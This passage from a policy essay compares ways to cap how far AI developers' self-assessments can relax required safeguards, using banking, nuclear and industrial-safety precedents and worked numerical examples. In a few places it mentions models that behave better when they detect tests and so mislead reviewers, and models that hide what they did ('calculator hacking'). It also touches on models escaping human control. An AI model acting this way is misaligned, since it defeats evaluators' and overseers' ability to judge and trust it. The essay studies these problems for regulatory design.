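The simplest alternative is to apply the standard obligations in full, whatever a developer's tests show. The Basel Committee took this approach to banks' shareholdings when it adopted the output floor, and CEPS describes the floor and this change as parallel responses. The Committee applied the approach only partly to loans to large companies. Banks still estimate the chance of default, but the supervisor sets the loss if the borrower defaults.

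Grant Thornton's *Regulatory Update* describes the restriction on these loans as a bar on using advanced models for portfolios with few defaults. AI developers similarly lack evidence about catastrophes. According to Risk.net's *US blows the floors off Basel III* (2026), US regulators fought hard for the output floor but now want to drop it and remove credit risk models altogether.

Refusing self-assessments is better than setting a floor when the assessments contain almost no information about the risk, when the default rules already separate dangerous models from safe ones, or when those rules are so easy to meet that relaxing them isn't worth the work of checking an assessment. A floor is better when developers know something important that the default rules miss. Without self-assessments, a developer that had removed dangerous biology from its training data would owe the same safeguards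 as one that hadn't, and would have less reason to remove it.

A regulator could use different methods for different risks. It could refuse self-assessments of whether a model might escape human control, where the evidence is poorest, and accept them with a floor for cyberattacks, where tests are more informative. As with the bank loans, it could also let developers measure what a model can do, while the regulator decides how serious the resulting harm would be.

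### Reviewing every assessment

Outside review can separate good assessments from bad ones, which a floor can't do. In the case with five very safe models and 9.5 wrong assessments, suppose reviewers catch nine in ten of the errors and never reject a correct assessment. About one wrong assessment then remains, so the chance that an approved assessment is wrong falls from 66% to 16%, and developers of safe models keep all their relief. If reviewers catch only three in ten of the errors, the chance is still 57%.

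Review is better than a floor if it catches most errors, especially if the default is too crude to be a good guide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that outside assessment of several companies is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment, which examined the danger from AI agents they use internally. But companies that volunteer for a pilot have less reason to hide problems than companies whose duties depend on the result.

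Nguyen and colleagues argue that a reliable evaluation system would need standards that aren't influenced by AI companies' money and funding agreements that guarantee access to models, including unreleased ones. Evaluators would also need careers that don't depend on a later job at a developer. Nguyen and colleagues cite credit rating agencies as a warning, because they were paid by the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The paper also recommends that evaluators say early evaluations give only provisional confidence. ARI adds that a private market for independent checks doesn't exist yet, so the government would have to provide them at first.

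In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that officials supervise developers as they supervise banks, rather than only check individual assessments. They would have access to internal documents, meetings and staff, and could order changes or delay a release. A supervisor could notice a danger that no fixed list of safeguards covers. But Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that pays much higher salaries, or may use their discretion arbitrarily. A floor is less flexible than supervision, but it limits the damage a weak or deferential supervisor can do.

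Reviewers may also miss the same risks as the developer, since a model that behaves better when it detects a test can mislead both. The most dangerous models could therefore need a floor even with good review.

### Liability and insurance

Instead of meeting a floor, developers could choose their own safeguards and pay for any harm they cause. This liability rewards safeguards that work, even if no regulator has recognised them, because a developer that prevents an accident avoids paying damages. Liability is better than a floor if a court can trace the harm to the developer, money can compensate the victims and the developer can pay.

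The largest disasters may not meet these conditions. Suppose a disaster would cost €100 billion and the developer has €20 billion. A safeguard that costs €10 million and lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.04 percentage points prevents €40 million of expected damage. But the developer's expected loss falls by only €8 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making AI developers liable for catastrophic losses up to a limit, even if they were not negligent, and requiring them to buy insurance, as is already done in nuclear power. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to study the risk, monitor the developer and recommend precautions. Trout regards this as an addition to regulation rather than a replacement.

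Finding enough insurance would be difficult. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the leading developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, and that insurers pass some of the risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. A jointly owned insurer would have few members, and a disaster that damaged the whole industry could weaken them all at once. Bond investors would bring in outside money, but only if someone could estimate the risk well enough to price it.

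A floor could apply alongside liability. It would require basic safeguards even from developers that couldn't pay for a disaster, while liability would give developers a reason to do more than the minimum. That reason would disappear if meeting the floor protected them from lawsuits, so ARI wants federal law to state that compliance gives no immunity.

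## Forms a floor on safeguards could take

To set a floor for AI, lawmakers would have to specify the safeguards a developer must keep even when its risk assessment is favourable. A bank regulator can set a floor as a percentage because every euro of capital absorbs losses equally well. Safeguards differ in kind, so a requirement to keep 72.5% of them would have no clear meaning.

In the hypothetical law described earlier, outside tests cost €3 million a year, protection against theft €10 million and monitoring of users €2 million, while incident reports cost almost nothing. If the 72.5% floor applies to the number of safeguards, a developer must keep three of the four (72.5% of four is 2.9). It would probably keep the three cheapest and drop protection against theft. If the floor applies to spending, the developer must spend about €10.9 million of the €15 million. It can't reach that without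 protection against theft, so it would keep that and the monitoring, and drop the outside tests. A spending floor would also penalize developers for becoming more efficient. A developer that learned to protect its model for €5 million would fall below the floor even if it kept all four safeguards.

Some safeguards can't be divided at all. Encrypting 72.5% of the copies of a model gives little protection, because a thief needs only one.

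Engineers in other industries also calculate the safety of their own designs. Their regulators and standards bodies have limited how far those calculations can reduce safety requirements, using rules other than a percentage.

### How IEC 61508 limits a device's safety level

A refinery might have a device that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for electronic systems of this kind. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, match each level to a tenfold range of failure probability. A SIL 1 system fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed. A SIL 4 system, which critical functions in railway signalling often require, fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times.

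The designer calculates this probability, so a favourable calculation could justify a cheaper design. To prevent that, the standard also limits the level a system may claim according to how it is built. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, explain that the limit stops designers from using overly optimistic failure figures to justify a design that is too simple. It depends on three properties:

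- **Complexity.** A type A component has well-defined ways of failing, fully predictable behaviour when it does, and dependable failure data. A component that lacks any of these is type B, as components with application software often are.
- **Safe failure fraction.** This is the share of all failures that either leave the protection working, such as a false alarm, or show up in the component's checks on itself.
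- **Fault tolerance.** This is the number of dangerous failures the system can suffer and still do its job. A single sensor has a tolerance of zero. Two sensors, either of which can close the valve, have a tolerance of one.

The table shows the highest level that a system of identical type B components may claim.

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
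| Below 60% | None | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose a pressure sensor with built-in software has 1,000 failures per billion hours of use. Of these, 400 are false alarms, 450 are dangerous failures that the sensor itself detects, and 150 are dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next inspection. Its safe failure fraction is (400 + 450) ÷ 1,000, or 85%, which puts it in the table's second row.

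If staff inspect the sensor once a year, a hidden failure lasts about six months on average. The chance that the sensor is out of order when the pressure rises is then about one in 1,500, which falls in the range for SIL 3. But for a single sensor in this row, the designer may claim only SIL 1. To claim SIL 2, the designer needs a second sensor. SIL 3 requires a system that still works after two sensors fail, such as three sensors of which any one can close the valve. If it takes two of the three to close the valve, the system can tolerate only one failure, so the designer may claim only SIL 2.

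The limit applies no matter how good the calculated figure is. *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) gives several reasons to distrust that figure. The figure covers only random hardware failures and usually leaves out software. The analyst may have missed some of the ways a component can fail, and the failure data are uncertain. Better calculations would remove some of these problems but not all.

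A designer can also meet the table's requirements without making anything safer. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that adding safe failures raises the safe failure fraction. If the sensor in the example produced 500 more false alarms per billion hours, its fraction would rise to 1,350 ÷ 1,500, or 90%. A single sensor could then qualify for SIL 2 with the same 150 hidden dangerous failures. The version they reviewed of IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, avoided this problem for sensors and valves because the tolerance it required for them did not depend on the fraction.

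Lundteigen and Rausand also ask what the values in the table are based on and whether such rules can give false comfort. They still consider the limits useful for preserving good practice. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, keeps the tables and adds requirements on common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at once. Voting on the new edition closed in November 2026, according to the IEC.

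An advanced AI model would meet every criterion for type B. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training produces that logic and nobody designs it part by part. Nobody can list all the ways a model might fail, so the model has no safe failure fraction and the table can't apply to it directly. An AI rule could still copy the method of limiting what a firm may claim according to features that an inspector can see.

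### Claim limits in British nuclear regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that a nuclear site's operator can claim for its safety systems. The operator must show how reliable the systems are, and ONR tells its inspectors the highest reliability to accept.

Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), an operator should generally not claim that a computer-based safety system will fail less often than about three in every ten times it is needed. To claim greater reliability, the operator must show that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, and a team independent of the supplier must examine the finished system. Even then, the lowest failure rate ONR considers justifiable for a single computer-based system is one in 10,000.

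Testing alone would rarely support a better figure. A developer would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million.

ONR also worries about operators that combine many small claims into a large one. Three weak systems that each fail three times in ten would all fail only 2.7% of the time if their failures were independent. But the same software fault might affect all three, so the claimed rate of all three failing should be no lower than about 10%.

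ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) apply the same reasoning to equipment in general. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. But the same flood or maintenance error could disable both. ONR therefore does not accept claims that a simple system will have a common-cause failure less often than once in 100,000 demands. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be once in 10,000 or once in 1,000. An operator that needs a lower rate should provide at least two independent safety measures.

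These figures are judgements about what current data and methods can support. ONR acknowledges this about the limit of one in 100,000, and would consider a strong case for a better figure in exceptional circumstances.

A cautious limit can distort other decisions. A plant's risk model compares thousands of possible failures to show where improvements would help most, and it normally uses best estimates. Research published by ONR found that analysts lack guidance on making best estimates for software, and that without such estimates software failures can artificially dominate the results. An operator might then spend money on software that is already good and neglect a worn valve. It can avoid this by using a cautious figure in its claim to the regulator and a best estimate to set its own priorities. An AI developer with a claim limit should also keep both figures.

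### Layers of defence in American nuclear regulation

The operator of an American reactor can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to relax a requirement, and can support the request with a calculation of how often chains of failures would damage the reactor core. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the regulatory guide for such requests, sets out five principles:

- The change meets current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
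- It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several successive protections in case one fails.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The operator monitors the effects.

The calculation is most useful for showing that an increase in risk is small. It can support the case for the other principles but can't replace them. For defence in depth, the NRC considers four layers: a robust plant, systems that prevent damage to the core, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public, for instance through evacuation. The operator has to show that a change would not significantly weaken any of them, and should not rely on a risk calculation alone to do so.

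The guide would not support dropping evacuation plans even if an operator calculated that core damage at its plant was so unlikely that the plans hardly affected the total risk. It treats the layers as protection against failures that nobody has foreseen and that the calculation therefore leaves out.

Other parts of the guide limit what an operator can offer in exchange for a weaker protection. An operator that combines several changes in one request should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam generator tube, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. It should also not rely too heavily on procedures and inspections to make up for weaker equipment. The NRC also tracks the cumulative effect of changes so that many small increases in risk don't add up unnoticed.

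The drawback is vagueness. A designer can look up the right cell in the IEC table, while an NRC reviewer has to decide whether the layers are in "reasonable balance". That judgment takes expertise, and two reviewers could disagree.

The NRC now wants to give risk calculations more weight. In July 2026 it proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would let operators use numerical results to show that a change to a plant adds no more than a minimal risk. It expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. The commission's outside experts supported the plan in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). They noted that, under the rule, a change could add no more than five chances in ten million of core damage per reactor each year,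 and that operators would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins however small the calculated increase.

The draft guidance treats a reactor that meets the existing rules as having enough defence in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed for the large water-cooled reactors those rules were written for, but doubted that this holds for new designs with different coolants and little operating history. A list of safeguards written for chatbots could similarly leave gaps when developers release agents that act on their own for days.

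The same proposal would relax a floor similar to Basel's. Reactor owners must currently guarantee money to dismantle their plants, in at least the minimum amounts set by the regulations. The NRC proposes to let owners of some new reactors use their own lower estimates. A numerical minimum was practical for this obligation because it is a sum of money. For physical protections, the NRC asks what would remain in each layer.

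### Five ways to write a floor for AI

The table defines five forms that a floor on safeguards could take. The figures are only illustrations.

| Form | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Some safeguards apply whatever the assessment | Protection against theft and incident reports in every case |
| Tier limit | An assessment can lower a model by only a set number of tiers | From tier 4 to tier 3, but no further |
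| Weighted score | Safeguards earn points, and the points must reach a set share of the default | 60 points out of 100 |
| Minimum quantities | Measurable safeguards have a minimum amount | 290 hours of outside tests |
| Claim limit | A developer may not claim a risk below a set figure | No better than one failure in 10,000 attempts |

The possible forms of a floor on safeguards fail in different ways, so a regulator needs to know which errors each one catches and how a developer could comply with it on paper without protecting anyone.

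### A list of safeguards that always apply

The simplest form is a list of required safeguards. A developer that leaves one out entirely, for any reason, breaches the floor. If a model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the developer might underestimate its risk but would still have to protect it from theft. An inspector can enforce the list without assessing the developer's risk estimate.

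But a list does not show how well a safeguard works. A developer could install monitoring software without assigning anyone to read the alerts. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules, although easier to enforce, can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A rule that names a particular filter may still require it years after users have learned to bypass it.

The list can name purposes instead of products, as the EU's Code of Practice does for security, and could group those purposes into layers like the NRC's. For biological weapons, a developer could use four layers of safeguards: keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, block dangerous requests, detect users who get past the block, and limit the damage by closing accounts and alerting the authorities. The rule would require at least one effective measure in each layer and let the developer choose it. If the developer's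 tests showed that the model knew little about viruses, it could use a cheaper filter but could not remove the layer.

Naming purposes makes inspection harder, because someone has to judge whether a measure is effective. The regulator would also have to check that the layers are independent. A developer might use one AI model to answer questions, decide which questions to block and watch for suspicious users. These would count as three layers, but a single well-disguised request could get past all of them.

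### A limit on how many tiers a model can fall

Many AI rules and company frameworks sort models into tiers with different safeguards. Suppose a law has four tiers, and a new model belongs in tier 4 by default because of its training compute. The developer's assessment would put it in tier 1. If the law lets an assessment lower a model by at most one tier, the model goes to tier 3.

This form partly corrects large errors but does not correct an error of a single tier. If the model really belonged in tier 4, the limit has corrected two of the three tiers by which the assessment was wrong. But a developer that wrongly put the model in tier 3 would get all the relief it asked for.

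IEC 61508 contains a similar limit. *Rationale*, by the chipmaker Microchip, explains that two sufficiently independent components can together count as one level higher than either does alone. For example, two level 1 components can make a level 2 system. Designers may use this method only once, so they can't combine two such systems to reach level 3.

An AI rule would need the same condition. Otherwise a developer could move a model from tier 4 to tier 3, release a slightly changed version and move that one to tier 2. The regulator can prevent this by counting each reduction from the default tier.

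The effect of a tier limit also depends on what each tier requires. If tier 3 requires little more than tier 1, preventing a developer from dropping below tier 3 adds almost no protection. This is a particular danger where developers write their own tiers, since a company that expected to land in tier 3 could remove that tier's requirements beforehand. A developer might also try to get a lower default tier, for instance by keeping its training compute just below the threshold for tier 4.

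### A weighted score and the three-risk example

A weighted score is the form closest to the Basel output floor. The regulator assigns points to each safeguard, adds up the points that the default duties require, and sets the minimum share of that total that a developer must meet. This puts different safeguards on one scale, but the regulator has to decide how many hours of testing are worth as much as a filter.

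Suppose the default requires 100 points of safeguards: 40 against biological weapons, 40 against cyberattacks and 20 against autonomy, the danger that a model acts against its developer's or users' wishes. The developer's own assessment would justify 10, 35 and 20. The table applies a floor of 60%, first to the total and then to each risk.

| Risk | Default | Developer's assessment | 60% of default | Higher of the two |
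|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 40 | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Cyber | 40 | 35 | 24 | 35 |
| Autonomy | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 60 | 79 |

The total of 65 points passes an aggregate floor of 60, although the biological safeguards are at a quarter of their default. The developer could even remove them completely and still meet the floor by keeping the cyber and autonomy safeguards in full, which total exactly 60 points. A separate floor for each risk would raise the biological safeguards from 10 points to 24 and the total to 79.

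A higher aggregate floor would not have the same effect. If the regulator raised it to 79%, the developer would need 14 more points but could choose where to add them. Even if points above the default for a risk didn't count, it could add five to cyber and only nine to biological, bringing biological to 19. If they did count, it could add all 14 to cyber and leave biological at 10.

Under the output floor, banks can offset one portfolio against another, and capital can absorb any loss. But protection against cyberattacks does nothing to stop someone from making a biological virus, so an AI score should have a separate floor for each risk. For the same reason, the NRC doesn't let an operator trade safety in one kind of accident for safety in another.

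The problem can return within a single risk. Suppose the 40 biological points consist of 16 for a filter on dangerous requests, 12 for monitoring users, 8 for outside tests and 4 for staff training. A developer that dropped the filter and kept the rest would have 24 points and meet the floor exactly. Setting a floor for each safeguard would prevent this, but it would turn the score into a list of required safeguards.

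A regulator can use a weighted score to identify a developer that has cut back on nearly all its safeguards. But this is the easiest form to satisfy without improving safety, because developers will look for the easiest points, much as a designer can raise the safe failure fraction by making false alarms more common. If training courses earn points, companies will hold many of them. The regulator could keep adjusting the weights, but it would have little evidence to base them on.

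### Minimum quantities

A percentage makes sense as a floor for a safeguard measured in amounts. If the default is 400 hours of outside testing, a floor of 72.5% is 290 hours. The regulator could also set a minimum share of conversations that a developer must monitor. For incident reports, the floor would be a maximum delay, such as 15 days, however minor the developer thinks the incident is.

A floor that sets minimum quantities rules out token safeguards that would satisfy a simple list of requirements. If it requires a minimum number of hours of outside testing, for example, a developer can't comply by inviting an evaluator for one afternoon, and an inspector can check the hours and dates from records.

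A floor set as a quantity may measure effort rather than protection. Inexperienced testers can spend 290 hours on a model without finding anything. A floor on monitoring has the same weakness, because protection depends on the share of dangerous requests that the developer notices. The table compares two developers.

| | Conversations monitored | Dangerous requests recognised when monitored | Dangerous requests noticed |
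|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Developer B | 60% | 90% | 54% |

A floor of 90% on coverage would accept developer A and reject developer B, even though B notices almost three times as many dangerous requests. The calculation also assumes that these requests are spread evenly. A developer could meet the floor while leaving out one service that carries the other 10% of conversations, and anyone with bad intentions would have a reason to use that service.

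If the 15-day deadline runs from when a developer classifies an event as an incident, the developer can postpone it by delaying the classification. The 15 days should start when anyone at the company first learns of the event.

A better minimum would measure results. Independent testers could send disguised dangerous requests through each of the developer's services, without warning, and count how many the developer detects. The developer would have to catch a set share in every service. The testers would need new requests each time, because the developer might learn to recognise the old ones. This costs more than checking records, but a developer with weak safeguards would find it much harder to pass.

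### A limit on the claimed risk

A claim limit applies to the assessment itself, as ONR's limits do, while the other forms limit what a developer may do after its assessment. A claim limit is useful where a law eases a developer's safety obligations based on an estimated risk.

Suppose a developer may drop outside tests if fewer than one in 100,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon would succeed. It has three barriers, each of which fails to stop one dangerous request in 100: the model's refusals, a filter, and account monitoring. Multiplying these rates gives one success in a million attempts, so the developer qualifies easily.

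The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently. If one request in 1,000 is disguised in a way that gets past all three, the true rate is at least one in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate. A claim limit of one in 10,000 would still understate the risk by a factor of at least ten, but the developer could not claim to be below one in 100,000 and would have to keep the outside tests.

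A claim limit has to be set together with the threshold for relief, because the threshold determines whether the limit has any effect. If the law granted relief for risks below one in 1,000, a developer barred from claiming a risk lower than one in 10,000 could still qualify, and the limit would change nothing. If the limit is above the threshold, as in the example, the developer cannot qualify for relief through any calculation.

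A claim limit restricts the confidence a developer can gain by multiplying small numbers, even when it made every estimate honestly. A developer can get round the limit by being optimistic about a figure that has no limit. Suppose the legal test is the yearly chance of a successful attempt, but the limit covers only the barriers, for which the developer can claim no better than one failure in 1,000 attempts. With ten attempts a year, the yearly chance is about one in 100. If the developer instead assumes one attempt every ten years, it falls to one in 10,000. Applying the limit to the final figure prevents this, just as the output floor applies to the result of a bank's models and not to each input.

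A more basic problem with a numerical limit is that developers' tests mostly measure what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. If a developer never states a probability, there is no figure to compare with the limit.

The limit could be stated in words rather than numbers until better estimates exist. A developer that relied only on its own tests could call a risk no better than "moderate", however good the results. It could claim "low" only after independent evaluators had examined the model with full access. ONR's rules for software similarly require both good development and an independent check to support a better claim. A developer could still choose an evaluator that is easy to satisfy, so the regulator should approve or assign the evaluators.

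### Combining the forms

Lundteigen and Rausand describe a weakest-link principle in IEC 61508, under which a system receives the lowest of the levels it achieves for hardware, for software and for avoiding mistakes in design and use, so an excellent result in one can't compensate for a poor result in another. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to meet each of several floors separately.

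For the four safeguards in the hypothetical law, a sensible combination would be:

- **Protection against theft** belongs on a list, with a stated objective, because partial protection may be worth little.
- **Outside tests** need a minimum amount of time and access, with evaluators the regulator has approved.
- **Monitoring of users** needs a minimum share of planted requests that the developer must notice in each service.
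- **Incident reports** belong on the list with a fixed deadline.

A claim limit could then apply to the assessment that decides any remaining relief. A tier limit is a reasonable addition where the law already specifies what each tier contains. The weighted score looks most like the Basel rule but adds the least, because it needs separate floors to stop developers from trading one safeguard for another.

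Each extra floor can only reduce the relief a developer gets from its own risk assessment, and the regulator needs staff to check that developers meet it. A regulator with ten inspectors would do better to enforce a few of the five forms than to publish them all without checking any.

The engineering rules also let firms with better evidence go beyond the usual limits. IEC 61508 has an alternative route that doesn't use the safe failure fraction. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that this route requires extensive data from real use and a stated level of confidence in the failure figures. ONR will consider an exceptional case, and an American operator can apply for an exemption. An AI floor could include a similar exception for unusual models, such as the weather forecaster described earlier, as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place until the regulator agrees.

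## How the level of an AI floor could be set

Most of these floors need a number, such as the minimum hours of outside testing or the share of planted requests that a developer must notice. Banking's floor is 72.5%, but that is no reason to use the same number for AI. Regulators negotiated it rather than deriving it from measurements of banks' errors. Stefan Ingves, then chairman of the Basel Committee, described it as a compromise that not every member thought correct, according to American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules* (2017).

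The floor's percentage also depends on the standardised figures it is applied to. If those figures had all been a tenth higher, a floor of about 66% would have given the same protection.

An AI regulator could set a level in at least four ways, which need different data.

| Basis for the level | Data it needs | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error of past assessments | Many assessments, each paired with what the model later turned out to do | Some for everyday misbehaviour, very little for catastrophic risks |
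| Cost of the two mistakes | How often assessments are far too low, what unneeded safeguards cost, and how much damage missing ones allow | Reasonable figures only for the cost of safeguards |
| Target share of developers to be bound | Each developer's assessment as a share of its default | Nothing until a law defines the default |
| Low start and a timetable | Dates, and the signs that would speed up or stop the increases | A regulator could write these now |

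### The measured error of past assessments

If a regulator knew how far past assessments had fallen short, it could set the floor high enough to cover most of the errors. Suppose it has records of 20 models whose developers claimed to need less than half of the default, and later evidence shows what each model needed. Twelve needed 40% of the default, five needed 60%, two needed 75% and one needed 90%. A floor of 60% would have been enough for 17 of the 20, and a floor of 75% for 19.

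The regulator still has to decide how many misses to accept, and 20 cases give only a rough estimate of how common misses would be. Even if none of the models had needed more than 75%, the share of such models that do could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI has produced some of the best data of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they compared the predicted rates with the actual ones, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The least accurate prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000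 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. But the method did no better on average for GPT-5.4 than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, which are the ones a regulator would worry about.

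A regulator could use errors like these to set a claim limit directly. If a developer predicts one failure per 100,000 answers, the regulator could require it to plan for five, or for 21 to cover the worst error so far. To set a floor on safeguards, the regulator would also have to know how much more protection a model needs when it fails five times as often. Neither the fivefold nor the 21-fold margin covers rare disasters. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

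For biological weapons, the measured errors include both overestimates and underestimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues found the opposite error. They asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with access to AI would complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet.

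The experts had underestimated how soon AI would answer a virologist's questions and overestimated how much the answers would help a novice in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. The report on the laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), suggests that written tests may overstate how useful AI is to novices. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to what today's models could do.

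Outsiders made these forecasts, but a developer that rates its own model also has to predict harm from test scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. A regulator therefore couldn't yet say whether past errors justify a high or low floor for biology.

Regulators could start collecting better data now by requiring developers to publish checkable predictions before each release and the results afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing parts of a risk model with controlled trials, since nobody can check the whole model against catastrophes that haven't happened. Expert panels simulated by AI models are cheaper. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), such panels predicted success rates on three cybersecurity tests to within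 about four to six percentage points on average. But this shows only that they can predict test scores, which is much easier than predicting damage.

### The cost of the two mistakes

A regulator that can quantify the harm from overburdening safe models and from requiring too little protection for dangerous ones can look for the floor that minimizes the total harm. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) applies this approach to yes-or-no warnings. If a missed event does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, false alarms get a weight of one in 20. The calculation is slightly longer for a floor because it can take any value in a range.

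Suppose every developer reports that its model needs 40% of the default. A share p of the models actually need 90%, and the rest need 40%, as reported. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it sets one floor, f, between 40% and 90%.

- A correctly assessed model now has f − 0.4 more protection than it needs. This excess costs c per unit, where one unit is the whole default.
- An underestimated model falls short by 0.9 − f. The harm is h times the square of that shortfall, so a large gap does much more damage than a small one.

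The average cost per model is then

(1 − p) × c × (f − 0.4) + p × h × (0.9 − f)²

As the floor rises, the burden on safe models grows at a rate of (1 − p)c, and the harm from dangerous ones shrinks at a rate of 2ph(0.9 − f). The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

f = 0.9 − (1 − p)c ÷ (2ph)

The formula is valid only when its result is between 0.4 and 0.9. Below 0.4, a floor isn't worth having, because any floor high enough to have an effect would cost more than the harm it prevented.

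In the hypothetical law described earlier, the full default safeguards cost €15 million a year, so c = 1 represents €15 million. With h = 20, a model whose risk is underestimated and that keeps 40% of the default safeguards causes expected harm of 20 × 0.5² = 5, or €75 million a year. If the risk of one model in ten is underestimated, the best floor is 0.9 − 0.9 ÷ 4, or 67.5% of the default safeguards.

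That is close to the Basel figure only because of the numbers chosen. Doubling h raises the floor to about 79%. Halving p instead lowers it to 42.5%, barely above what the developers asked for. The table shows other combinations, with c kept at 1.

| Share of models underestimated (p) | h = 10 | h = 20 | h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No useful floor | 42.5% | 66% |
| 10% | 45% | 67.5% | 79% |
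| 20% | 70% | 80% | 85% |

The answer therefore depends heavily on p and h, the two quantities that regulators know least about. Developers know roughly what their safeguards cost, but nobody knows reliably how many assessments are far too low.

Estimates of harm are no better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity. Even for the damage that cybercrime already does, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion a year with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If h were also uncertain by a factor of ten, say between 10 and 100, the best floor could be anywhere from 45% to 85.5% with p at 10%.

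Estimates vary even more for biological risks. Parry and colleagues asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

The formula can still help a regulator compare the costs of different mistakes. Suppose the regulator sets the floor at 67.5%, but p is really 5%. The floor then costs about €0.9 million a year more per model than having no floor. If p is 10% as assumed but h is really 40, the same floor saves about €8 million per model. With these numbers, the regulator loses much less if it sets a floor and has overestimated how often developers are wrong than if it sets no floor and has underestimated the harm.

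A regulator that is unsure about h should use its average value, not its most likely one. If h is probably 20 but has a one in ten chance of being 200, the average is 38 and the best floor rises from 67.5% to 78%. Because a small chance of much greater harm has a large effect on the floor, the regulator should publish its reasons for believing that chance exists.

The formula also assumes that harm rises with the square of the shortfall. If harm rose in proportion to the shortfall instead, the best floor would nearly always be at one end of the range, either 40% or 90%. And the formula treats p as fixed, although a floor can change how honestly developers report and how much they spend on making models safer.

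### A target share of developers

A regulator could set the floor without estimating harm, by deciding how many developers it should bind. Suppose ten developers' own assessments would put their requirements at 35%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the default. A floor of 55% would raise the requirements of three of them.

The share of firms that a floor binds is weak evidence of how good their assessments are. Risk.net's *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks* reports a Basel Committee estimate that the 72.5% output floor would bind 41% of banks in Europe, 6% in the Americas and 34% in the rest of the world. European banks' models may be more optimistic, or the standardised weights may fit European loans badly, and either could explain the higher European share.

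The share of banks that a floor binds also changes with the floor's level. Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reported that the output floor would bind 24% of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. The Basel timetable raises the floor over that period, so the increase is not evidence that banks' assessments are getting worse.

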